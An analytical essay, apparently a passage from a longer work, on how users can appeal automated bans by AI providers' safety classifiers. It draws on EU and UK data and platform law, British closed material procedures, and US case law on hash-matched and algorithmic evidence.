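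Dun & Bradstreet objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a blanket rule denying access whenever trade secrets are involved. A provider that fears revealing how to evade its classifier would therefore have to persuade the authority or a court, at least if it refused on grounds of trade secrecy.

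These rights protect only natural persons, not companies, so the security firm cannot use them, however little a human contributed to its suspension. The firm's tester could request their own personal data, but the suspended account belongs to the firm, and under customer-held storage the provider has no conversations to hand over. A freelance penetration tester with a personal subscription may therefore have a right to contest a ban, while a ten-person company doing the same work does not.

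In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make automated bans easier to defend. The person could still ask for human intervention. Another amendment would let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data, and a provider might try to use it to refuse a user who wants evidence for an appeal. The package would also repeal the 2019 regulation for business users. The proposals have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

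### Complaint duties in other countries

Section 71 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires "Category 1" services to have systems designed to ensure that they suspend or ban users only in accordance with their terms. This category is meant only for the largest services on which people encounter content from other users. Providers write their own terms, so a provider whose terms let it suspend anyone it suspects of misuse can do so and still comply with section 71. The Act places separate complaint duties on search services, but complaints about wrongful moderation are mainly for owners of websites that disappear from the results, not for banned searchers.

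OpenAI accepts complaints from UK users who think it has broken the Online Safety Act, or has used "proactive technology", such as classifiers, in a way its terms do not allow. The second ground might well cover a mistaken flag. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of 10 business days, but says the company will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share, so a user with a justified complaint could hear nothing.

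OpenAI has a similar form and target for Australia, where it explicitly accepts appeals against enforcement that followed its use of proactive technology. *The Australian Online Safety Act*, a page on its site, says users can also report concerns about OpenAI's compliance to the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator. The page describes the commissioner's work on bullying, intimate images and illegal content, but doesn't mention reopening accounts.

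Brazil enacted a law on protecting children online in September 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil's Digital ECA* (2025) explains. In response, OpenAI's *The Brazilian Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents* (2026) invites users to appeal moderation decisions by email or through its support service, but promises only that the company "may reassess". Brazil's general data protection law is more useful to someone banned by a classifier. It lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their data, although it does not require a human reviewer.

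OpenAI says its additional appeals in these three countries relate to actions "subject to regulations in your jurisdiction". Those regulations mainly concern illegal or harmful content and child protection, so an accusation of cyber abuse in a private conversation may not qualify.

American state law offers little more. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that would make large social networks explain some of their moderation decisions, and the Texas law also provides for appeals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. Both laws were written for networks where people post to one another, so they probably would not cover a private conversation with a model. California's privacy law lets residents obtain the personal data that larger businesses hold about them. Its regulations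 on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not access to an AI service.

### Rights and gaps for a suspended AI user

For the security firm, the right-hand column contains an obstacle in every row.

| Right | Who holds it | Covered service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due process under the U.S. Constitution | People and companies | Government bodies | Private AI providers are not state actors |
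| Contractual promises | The customer | Any service with a contract | The provider usually writes the terms and caps damages |
| Notice and a chance to reply under the German Facebook rulings | Users whose contracts German law governs | Facebook, and possibly similar services | Courts may not extend it to private conversations with a model |
| Statement of reasons, Digital Services Act Article 17 | People and companies | Hosting services | An API that stores nothing for the customer is probably not a host |
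| Internal complaint, Article 20 | People and companies | Online platforms, except small firms | Private conversations are not available to the public |
| Outside dispute body, Article 21 | People and companies | Online platforms, except small firms | Same as Article 20, and the decision does not bind the provider |
| Risk assessments and audits of very large services | The public, through regulators and auditors | ChatGPT as a search engine, from January 2027 | No individual appeal |
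| Human intervention and a right to contest, GDPR Article 22 | Natural persons | Any company making solely automated decisions with significant effects | Companies have no claim, and a hobbyist's loss may be too small |
| Information about the logic, GDPR Article 15 | Natural persons | The same automated decisions | Companies have no claim, and trade secrets may limit the answer |
| Suspension only under the terms, UK Online Safety Act section 71 | Users of the service | Category 1 services | The provider can write broad terms |
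| Review of automated decisions under Brazilian data protection law | Natural persons | Any company making solely automated decisions | The reviewer need not be human |

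## Court procedures that rely on secret evidence

European data protection law can require a company to show a court a trade secret that it withholds from the user. British courts have gone further and decided whole cases on evidence that one side never sees. They use a closed material procedure, in which the government shows its secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate for the excluded party.

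### A closed material procedure step by step

Suppose a man sues the British government for damages, claiming that its agents helped a foreign state detain and mistreat him. The government's defence depends on an informer's reports. The Justice and Security Act 2013 allows a court to hear that defence in secret. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, sets out the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), which the Act required.

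A minister usually begins by applying to the court for a declaration. The minister must first have considered public interest immunity, an older rule that removes a sensitive document from the case, so that neither side can rely on it. The judge must then find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The judge may refuse even if both conditions are met, but Ouseley found that no judge had ever used this discretion.

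The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate, who can at first talk freely with the claimant and his lawyers. Once the government serves the secret material on the advocate, the claimant can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs the court's permission to reply with anything more than an acknowledgement. The government sees the proposed message and may object to it. When a case has two special advocates, one sometimes delays reading the secret material to keep talking to the claimant.

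The advocate and the judge receive all the relevant material, and the advocate lists the passages that the government could safely release. The government responds to each request. The two sides agree on many of them, and the judge rules on the rest. Sometimes the government only has to black out a name, and sometimes it replaces a document with a gist. The judge can also approve written questions that direct the claimant to an issue he needs to address, without revealing the evidence behind it.

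If the judge refuses permission to withhold a document, the government may still keep it secret, but the judge can then bar the government from relying on it. If the document would have helped the claimant, the judge can order the government to drop a point or make a concession. The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after a judge refused permission.

At the trial, the claimant and his lawyers leave the room while the court considers the secret evidence. The special advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses and call others, although the advocates told Ouseley that they had called evidence in only one case. Afterwards the judge writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the claimant cannot read, so a claimant who loses may never learn the main reason. The government has five days to object if it thinks the open judgment would reveal something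 harmful.

### How the courts arrived at the gist rule

Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a security risk. A panel of advisers considered the secret evidence, but he could not have a lawyer before the panel, and its advice did not bind the minister. He spent years in detention. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state might have to use confidential material, but held that no court had properly reviewed Chahal's detention. It noted that in Canada a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses in the person's absence. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal for such cases in which special advocates could appear.

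Special advocates soon appeared elsewhere. In *R (Roberts) v Parole Board* (2005), the board wanted to consider evidence against a prisoner's release, but showing it to the prisoner might have endangered an informant. The House of Lords held that the board could show the evidence to a special advocate instead. Lord Bingham, one of the judges, later wrote that none of them had thought a hearing would be fair if the person knew too little about the case against them to challenge it effectively.

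In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by eleven men whom Britain had detained as suspected international terrorists, the European Court held that a special advocate could not do a useful job unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. An allegation that he had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates would be specific enough, because he could offer an alibi or another reason for being there without knowing who had informed on him. But the hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and kept the decisive evidence secret.

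Less than four months later, the House of Lords applied this ruling in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), known as *AF (No 3)*. The case concerned three men under control orders, which restricted the freedom of people whom the government suspected of involvement in terrorism. The government told AF only that it suspected him of links with Islamist extremists. He showed that he had innocent links with the people it named, and both sides accepted that the open evidence did not justify the suspicion, so the case against him depended on secret evidence. The government alleged that another of the men, AE, had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain, but this was too vague for him to do anything except deny it.

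In *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords held that a person under a control order must be told at least enough about the allegations to give effective instructions in response to them, however convincing the secret evidence is. The government can still keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret.

The government argued that special advocates could largely make up for the missing information. The special advocates disagreed. They adopted Ouseley's explanation, given while he was still a judge, that an advocate can expose contradictions in the evidence and suggest innocent interpretations of it, but cannot supply an explanation that only the accused person knows.

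A harder question was whether the government should have to disclose the gist even if nothing the person said could change the result. Lord Justice Sedley, dissenting in the court below, thought it "seductively easy" to believe that a case has no answer after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in the Lords, was not fully convinced. He thought experienced judges with good special advocates could have recognised the hopeless cases without much risk of injustice. But he supported a fixed rule requiring disclosure because the government only had to show reasonable suspicion. Evidence that meets this low standard may be overwhelming, or it may be innocent conduct that somebody has misread, and a judge cannot always tell which. He also mentioned the resentment that people and their families feel when nobody explains a penalty.

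Lord Hoffmann thought the European Court's ruling was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders, but he accepted that Britain had to follow it. The Home Secretary later revoked the orders against AF and AE rather than disclose more. If either man was dangerous, protecting his right to a fair hearing made the public less safe, but nobody outside the closed proceedings can judge whether either was.

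Companies can benefit from the gist rule too. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the *AF (No 3)* minimum applied and that the bank needed enough information to refute the case rather than merely deny it.

### Why Kashif Tariq had no right to a gist

In August 2006 the police arrested the brother and cousin of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, while investigating a plot to attack transatlantic flights. They released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin. Nothing suggested that Tariq had taken part, but the Home Office withdrew his security clearance because it feared people connected with the plot might press him to abuse his position. Tariq claimed the Home Office had discriminated against him because of his race and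 religion, and it wanted to defend itself partly with secret evidence.

In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist of the secret evidence. Lord Mance distinguished detention, control orders and asset freezes, which directly restrict personal freedom, from a claim for damages against the government. He also relied on European decisions about security vetting. In one, Sweden had refused a man a job at a naval museum because of information he could not see, and the European Court of Human Rights had found no violation of his rights.

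The majority also relied on the protections Tariq still had. An independent tribunal would consider all the evidence, and a special advocate would argue for him. Lord Kerr dissented. According to the court's press summary of *Tariq*, he thought that withholding information from a claimant and then using it to defeat his claim breaches his right to a fair trial, which only unambiguous legislation could take away.

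On the same day, the UK Supreme Court decided *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), a case that former detainees brought over their treatment at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere. The government had estimated that up to 250,000 documents might be relevant, and that deciding which ones to withhold under public interest immunity could take three years. It asked for a closed material procedure instead. The parties settled the claims before the ruling, but the court still held that judges could not order such a procedure in an ordinary damages claim without Parliament's authority.

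Lord Dyson explained why a closed material procedure is unfair. The government can use a document that the claimant cannot answer, whereas neither side can use a document that a judge excludes under public interest immunity. The government also has an advantage in choosing when to ask for secrecy, because the claimant does not know whether the hidden documents would help him.

Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act two years later. Ministers argued that without it the government would have to pay to settle claims it could not defend openly. The Act does not let a court override the right to a fair trial, so the *AF (No 3)* minimum can still apply. But courts have commonly held that the minimum does not apply to someone who brings a claim, like the man in the example suing over his detention.

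The Supreme Court heard Bank Mellat's challenge in March 2013. During the hearing it decided that it could consider closed material on appeal and held a closed session. In a judgment that June, Lord Neuberger wrote that the lower court's closed judgment contained nothing that could have affected the Supreme Court's reasoning, and he urged lawyers and judges to avoid closed sessions where possible. In a separate judgment, a majority quashed the Treasury's order, partly because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond before imposing it.

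### Contact with the person in Canada and the United States

Canada's ministers can sign a security certificate against a foreigner they consider dangerous, which can lead to detention and deportation if a judge upholds it. They signed one against Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, in 2003. The judge could consider secret evidence, but nobody who had seen it argued for Charkaoui. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because even a conscientious judge could not make up for the lack of someone to challenge the evidence on his behalf. The court pointed out that lawyers for a Canadian intelligence review committee had been able to see the secret evidence against a person and then question that person, as long as they did not reveal the evidence.

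Canada's Parliament created special advocates in 2008 but required them, once they had seen the secret evidence, to get a judge's permission before discussing the case with anyone. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in *Canada v Harkat* (2014). It held that judges should give permission generously and refuse only if the government shows a real rather than speculative risk of harm. The person the case is against must also receive enough information throughout to instruct their own lawyers and guide the special advocate.

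The American government's no-fly list bars people from boarding aircraft. Travellers who complained used to receive a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* factors to a claim by thirteen people whom airlines had turned away. She held that the procedure was unconstitutional because people could not correct a mistake without knowing the reasons for their listing. She suggested the government could give them an unclassified summary, or show classified information to a lawyer with security clearance.

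The government now tells American citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List and, where possible, gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld this procedure for plaintiffs who had remained on the list, even though the government withheld some of its reasons and evidence and did not offer them a live hearing.

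| Procedure | Who answers the secret evidence | Contact after seeing it | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| British control order | Special advocate | With the court's permission, after the government has seen the message | Enough to give effective instructions |
| British claim like Tariq's | Special advocate | Same as for a control order | No fixed minimum |
| Canadian security certificate | Special advocate | With a judge's permission, which judges should give generously | Enough to instruct lawyers and guide the advocate |
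| American no-fly list | Usually nobody | Not applicable | Confirmation of listing and, where possible, a summary |

An American on the no-fly list can discuss the case freely with a lawyer, but the lawyer normally knows only what the summary reveals. In Britain, the special advocate knows the evidence but cannot freely ask the client about it. The Canadian approach seems better than either, at least on paper, because it requires a summary and makes it easier to ask follow-up questions.

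### How well the British procedure has worked

Ouseley concluded that the 2013 Act had achieved its main aim. Courts could decide cases they would otherwise have had to abandon, and claimants sometimes benefited. Campaign Against Arms Trade, which challenged British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, won in the Court of Appeal. Ouseley thought it had succeeded only because the court could consider closed material.

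His review does not settle whether the procedure is fair. He was asked to examine how the Act worked, not whether Parliament should have passed it. The lawyers who represent claimants in England and Wales did not respond to his call for evidence, and most of his evidence about daily practice came from the government and the special advocates.

The special advocates complained that officials often refused to let them send the claimant's lawyers an assessment of the case, especially an optimistic one, because it might reveal something about the secret evidence. As a partial solution, officials and advocates had arranged for a government team outside the litigation to check messages for security risks, so that advocates need not show them to the opposing lawyers. Ouseley recommended adding this arrangement to the court rules.

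Ouseley was also concerned about settlements. None of the damages claims he reviewed had been defended at a full trial. Many settled after the argument over disclosure but before the government had to release anything. By then, the government's lawyers knew how strong the secret evidence was, but the claimant's lawyers did not. The government objected to special advocates attending settlement talks, partly because they might accidentally reveal something secret. Ouseley recommended letting them attend if the claimant's lawyers wanted it, and letting them tell the government privately when they thought it was presenting its case unfairly.

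Advocates also lacked support staff, training and, in Northern Ireland, a secure place to work. While the Act was going through Parliament, the government promised them a searchable database of closed judgments. It created a first version in 2012 but did not maintain it. A library of closed judgments at the Royal Courts of Justice in London was so hard to reach that no advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it. Ouseley considered the lack of support a significant defect because the fairness of the procedure depends heavily on the advocates.

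The government was slow to respond. Ouseley completed his work in December 2021, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. That month, the special advocates published an answer to the government's submission to him. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) pointed out that the submission had still not been published. The UK Government's formal response, *Closed material procedure* (2024), appeared on 29 May 2024, eighteen months after the ministry published his report. A month earlier, 25 special advocates had told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the defects, the Law Gazette reported. Sixteen of them were King's Counsel, the most senior rank of barrister.

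The government has since adopted Ouseley's suggestion of publishing details of each case. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) also reports the court services' assurance that they have enough security-cleared staff. This assurance addresses one of Ouseley's concerns about the courts, but not the advocates' complaints about their own support.

The same report counts 13 applications and 16 declarations in the year to 24 June 2025. Some of the declarations were for applications made before that year. No judge revoked a declaration. Eleven of the 13 applications concerned Afghans seeking relocation to Britain or related decisions. In a company's challenge to a government order under the National Security and Investment Act, the court made a declaration four days after the application and decided a dispute about disclosure a month later. A wrongful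 arrest case took much longer. Police in Northern Ireland applied for a closed procedure in January 2016, and the court dismissed the claims in 2025.

### What would work for a suspended AI account

The hospital's security firm already has its own conversations, the kind of evidence that AF and Tariq were not shown. If it appeals, the provider's main secret is how its classifier detects abuse. This makes a closed hearing more promising in one respect. Lord Dyson noted in *Al Rawi* that a special advocate loses little by being unable to consult a client who knows nothing about the secret material. The penetration tester knows nothing about the classifier's threshold, so an independent expert could question the provider's engineers about it in private and lose little by not consulting the tester.

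The same expert could not find out in the closed hearing whether the hospital had agreed to the test. As Ouseley said of special advocates, some explanations can come only from the person concerned. The hearing could therefore show that a flag was weak evidence, but the firm would still have to prove its innocence some other way.

A provider might argue that it should not have to give a gist, because losing an account is more like losing a security clearance than being under a control order. That comparison is reasonable for a hobbyist with a $20 subscription. The security firm could reply that Bank Mellat also had only its business at stake. Another good answer is that Tariq had an independent tribunal and a special advocate. A provider that reviews its own decisions offers neither, so it cannot rely on *Tariq* to justify telling the user less.

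The case for the *AF (No 3)* minimum is also stronger for an account ban in one way. The British government feared exposing informers, whereas a provider that identifies a suspicious conversation is pointing to something the user wrote. Disclosure still carries a risk, because an attacker could learn which attempt the classifier caught. But the provider can name the conduct without explaining how it scored the conversation, just as the government could name a training camp without naming its informer. A flag also resembles the reasonable suspicion that worried Lord Phillips, because innocent work can easily trigger one.

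Under OpenAI's customer-held storage, the provider may not know enough to write the gist. British courts would not accept that excuse, because a government that cannot give the required gist has to stop relying on the evidence. If OpenAI followed that rule, it could not uphold a ban based only on "cyber abuse, high severity". The full alert OpenAI sends the customer might solve the problem if it identifies the conversations and the suspected conduct.

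Applying the rule strictly to the most dangerous cases would be risky. The Home Secretary could revoke AF's control order and still have the police or the security services watch him. A provider that restores the account of someone it suspects of building a biological weapon has fewer options, although it could restore access only to a weaker model. When the suspicion is that serious, it is probably better to keep the restriction while an independent person reviews the evidence than to restore full access because the provider will not explain its decision.

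Somebody outside the provider should also test its reasons for secrecy. In *Tariq*, a minister had the employment tribunal shorten one paragraph of its reasons for ordering a closed procedure and leave out another. The tribunal released the full text two months later. Lord Mance guessed that the special advocate had persuaded the authorities to allow this, and he thought the missing passages were unlikely to affect national security. In an earlier control order case, Lady Hale had observed that authorities under pressure tend to find they can disclose more than they first thought.

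Reviewing the need for secrecy one document at a time, as British courts do, would be far too slow for providers. If each advocate worked 800 hours in the first half of 2026 and spent just one hour per appeal, Anthropic would have needed about 500 advocates for its 398,000 appeals. But thousands of banned users face the same classifier, whereas each terrorism case has its own informers and intercepted calls. An independent reviewer could therefore decide once what the provider must disclose about the classifier, such as how often it wrongly flags penetration testers, and apply that ruling to every appeal until the provider changes the classifier. Individual hearings could then focus on unusual cases and on users with a lot to lose.

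The most valuable protection to copy is a judge who can see all the evidence, but it is also the hardest to arrange. In a British case, the government can hand its file to the court. In the security firm's case, the provider has the classifier and the firm has the conversations, so an independent decision-maker would need both, and perhaps the hospital's consent. The provider would also have to give this person the power to overrule it, since a reviewer who can only give advice would be in the same position as the panel that heard Chahal's case.

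The evidence also has to last until the hearing. In Charkaoui's second appeal, in 2008, the Supreme Court of Canada criticised the intelligence service for destroying its original interview notes and keeping only summaries. The court held that the service had to preserve the notes so that a judge could check the summaries against them. A safety signal is a far shorter summary than anything in Charkaoui's file, and the conversations behind it can expire after 30 days. As soon as a provider suspends an account, it should therefore tell the customer to preserve the record, and should itself preserve the version of the classifier that flagged the account.

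## How courts treat machine findings that no person has checked

A provider that suspends an account because of a flag trusts its software to have classified the conversations correctly. American police and prosecutors have similarly relied on reports from companies whose software matched a customer's file to a known image of child sexual abuse, although no employee had opened the file.

### Matched files that no employee opened

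Federal law does not require Google to search its customers' files, but Google must report any image of child sexual abuse it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Judge Pan wrote in *United States v. Johnson* (2026) that Google sent 547,875 of these reports in 2020. A trained reviewer first views and classifies an image, and Google stores its hash. If another customer uploads a file with a matching hash, an employee may open the file to confirm the match, or the system may report the file without a human check.

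The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police can repeat a private party's search without a warrant as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called drug agents. The agents could reopen it without a warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), people who received a package by mistake had read the explicit descriptions on boxes of film but had not watched the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to watch them.

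Federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, disagree about which of these cases an unopened match resembles. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) compared it to the FedEx package. They reasoned that someone at the company had already seen the same image in another account, and that matching was so accurate that an officer who opened the new file would learn nothing more. Judge Berzon (2021) took the opposite view for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson*, because an officer who looks at an image learns far more than a match reveals. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher*, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024). The court accepted, however, that a match may well give police good enough grounds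 for a warrant.

These rulings address the same problem, how much anyone knows about a file that only software has examined, but they don't decide whether a company may close an account. Suspended users also have a reason to be careful under this doctrine. If the hospital's security firm lets the provider's reviewer read its conversations, and the provider passes them to the police, the police could probably read the same material without a warrant.

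Several courts have ruled on the issue since 2025. *United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), a Fourth Circuit case, concerned 156 files that Google had matched in one account. A Google reviewer had opened 31 of them, and a detective later opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The trial judge had called Google's matching "exceedingly reliable", but the prosecutors had declined a hearing and offered no evidence of its reliability. On appeal, the government's lawyer said the chance of error was less than one in 9.2 quintillion, then conceded that no expert in the case had given that figure. The Fourth Circuit held that the government had to prove the technology was reliable and could not rely on findings from other cases. *Miller* had left it to the defendant to disprove the technology's reliability.

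Four months later, the Eleventh Circuit sided with *Miller* in *United States v. Brillhart*. Judge Newsom (2026) pointed out that this time the prosecution had produced evidence. An investigator and a Google records custodian had explained how the matching worked, and nobody had contradicted them. The D.C. Circuit then left the question open in *Johnson* because Google's tool for videos also flags slightly modified copies. Judge Pan knew of no court that had applied the doctrine to an inexact match.

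| Ruling | Could police open the file without a warrant? | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Reddick*, Fifth Circuit, 2018 | Yes | Admitted |
| *Miller*, Sixth Circuit, 2020 | Yes | Admitted |
| *Wilson*, Ninth Circuit, 2021 | No | Excluded |
| *Maher*, Second Circuit, 2024 | No | Admitted, because the police acted in good faith |
| *Lowers*, Fourth Circuit, 2026 | No | Admitted, because its link to the illegal search was too remote |
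| *Brillhart*, Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | Yes | Admitted |
| *Johnson*, D.C. Circuit, 2026 | Undecided | Admitted, because a magistrate had advised that no warrant was necessary |

So defendants who win the argument about the warrant often still lose. One exception is *United States v. Braun*, a trial court ruling from September 2025. A federal judge in Wisconsin refused to excuse the search on grounds of good faith, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

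In *Lowers*, more than seven months passed before the detective looked at the files, so waiting for a warrant would not have hampered the investigation. A provider that has suspended an account and holds readable records is in a similar position, because the user can do no more harm through that account while somebody reads the records.

### A match to a known file and a classifier's judgement

The Eleventh Circuit trusted the match in *Brillhart* because a person had already judged the same file. Judge Newsom wrote that the computer only saved somebody from having to confirm what a human reviewer had concluded. In a footnote, he left open whether a search with no human involvement could ever qualify.

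*Brillhart* cites several estimates of the chance that two different files accidentally share a hash, ranging from less than one in a billion to one in 9.2 quintillion. Suppose a provider compares 10 billion uploads with 10 million stored hashes, for a total of 100 quadrillion comparisons. At one in 9.2 quintillion, it should expect about 0.01 accidental matches. At one in a billion, it should expect 100 million. Hashing could not work at this scale if the true rate were anywhere near one in a billion, but a judge who quotes both figures as proof of near-perfect accuracy has not shown how often a real system makes mistakes.

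Human error is probably the greater danger. If reviewers had misjudged one in 1,000 of those 10 million images, 10,000 of the stored hashes would belong to lawful pictures, and the software would correctly match every copy of them. Judge Thacker cites a 2024 case, *United States v. Holmes*, in which Facebook reported a match for images that did not meet the legal definition of abuse material. There was also no sign in *Lowers* that Google kept the original images. If it kept only the hashes, someone would have to open the user's copy to discover such a mistake.

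A classifier's finding about a new image is a different kind of evidence, because no person has looked at that image or any copy of it. The classifier only scores how closely the image resembles other material. Judge Thacker objected that a reviewer who looks at a stranger's file cannot reduce the defendant's privacy in his own. Judge Newsom answered that the two files were the same, but that answer does not apply to a new image, which differs from the examples used to train the classifier.

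Anthropic uses both methods. In the first half of 2026 it sent the national center 15,079 reports, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unidentified material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming. These categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't say how many reports in each category turned out to be mistaken, so readers can't judge from these figures how reliable either method is.

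The flag on the security firm's account is the second kind of evidence. Nobody at the provider had read the tester's two conversations or identical ones, and the classifier had to infer a purpose from them. Even an exact match, such as a pasted file whose hash matched known malware, would not settle the firm's case. The match would identify the file, but people who test networks handle malware for legitimate reasons. An image of child abuse, by contrast, is generally illegal to possess whatever the reason.

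### Access to a secret method

Houston's school district rated teachers using scores from a private company, SAS, whose software estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. They did not first have to prove that any score was wrong, which would have been nearly impossible without knowing the method.

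The judge thought that when a public body bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that people cannot check, the proper remedy is to end that policy and let the algorithm's owner, here SAS, keep its trade secrets. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. An AI provider could follow the same rule by keeping its classifier secret and finding other evidence before it makes a ban permanent.

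The teachers' success fits the advice in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems. The paper recommends that people who challenge a system rely on procedural rights instead of arguing only about the technology. It also warns that getting an institution to carry out a promised change can take continued pressure, which a suspended user can hardly apply alone.

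Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to prison mentioned his high scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its maker would not disclose how the program weighed his answers and criminal record. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless rejected his challenge and allowed judges to consider the scores. It noted that Loomis could check the information that went into them, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

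Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the report containing it must carry written warnings. These include warnings that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. Such warnings remind a judge to be sceptical, but they don't help the judge work out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. A provider's reviewer who saw "cyber abuse, high severity" followed by "this flag may be mistaken" would have the same difficulty.

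A New Jersey appeals court went much further in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code. The company that makes TrueAllele offered to let them inspect the code under strict conditions, including that they take only handwritten notes and accept liability of $1 million if the code leaked. It also argued that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The court ordered the prosecution to produce the code and related documents under a protective order, which lets named people examine confidential material but forbids them to reveal it.

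The court had good reason to doubt that the company's own tests were enough. When outside experts examined a similar program that New York had used, they found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data. A program's developers may fail to test for a fault because they haven't thought of it or don't regard it as a fault.

*Loomis* and *Pickett* differ partly because the software served different purposes. Loomis had already admitted his crimes, and his score was one of several considerations, whereas TrueAllele supplied evidence that Pickett had committed a crime. A ban based only on a classifier's flag is closer to *Pickett*, since the provider would have no case without the flag.

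### The presumption that computers work correctly

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing that rule in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Commission thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by the data people entered.

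Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran those branches. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records that might reveal faults in Horizon. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction more than ten years later.

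Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from the Horizon computer system between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 to quash such convictions. In theory, a defendant could have challenged the presumption that the computer was working correctly, but according to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, this takes evidence that few people can get without access to the system.

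The presumption was not the only cause, since the Post Office also withheld evidence of faults. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* cautions that there is no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It may still have mattered, because prosecutors who don't have to prove that a system works have little reason to look for its faults.

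The presumption is still in force. The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising a response "in due course" on its page. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption in the Victims and Courts Bill. Under her amendment, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew the amendment after the minister promised further work. The bill became law in May without it.

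Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, understood that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. These can govern how one side challenges the other's evidence, but they may not be able to remove the presumption itself, because it is a common law rule. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was also a matter for the common law.

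The main argument for keeping the presumption is that computer evidence appears in so many cases, including routine driving offences, that the courts could not examine every machine. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that such evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts still function. The ministry has suggested limiting the work by reforming the rule only for evidence that software generates, not for evidence that a device merely records. Under that distinction, the tester's conversations would count as recorded evidence and the classifier's flag as generated evidence.

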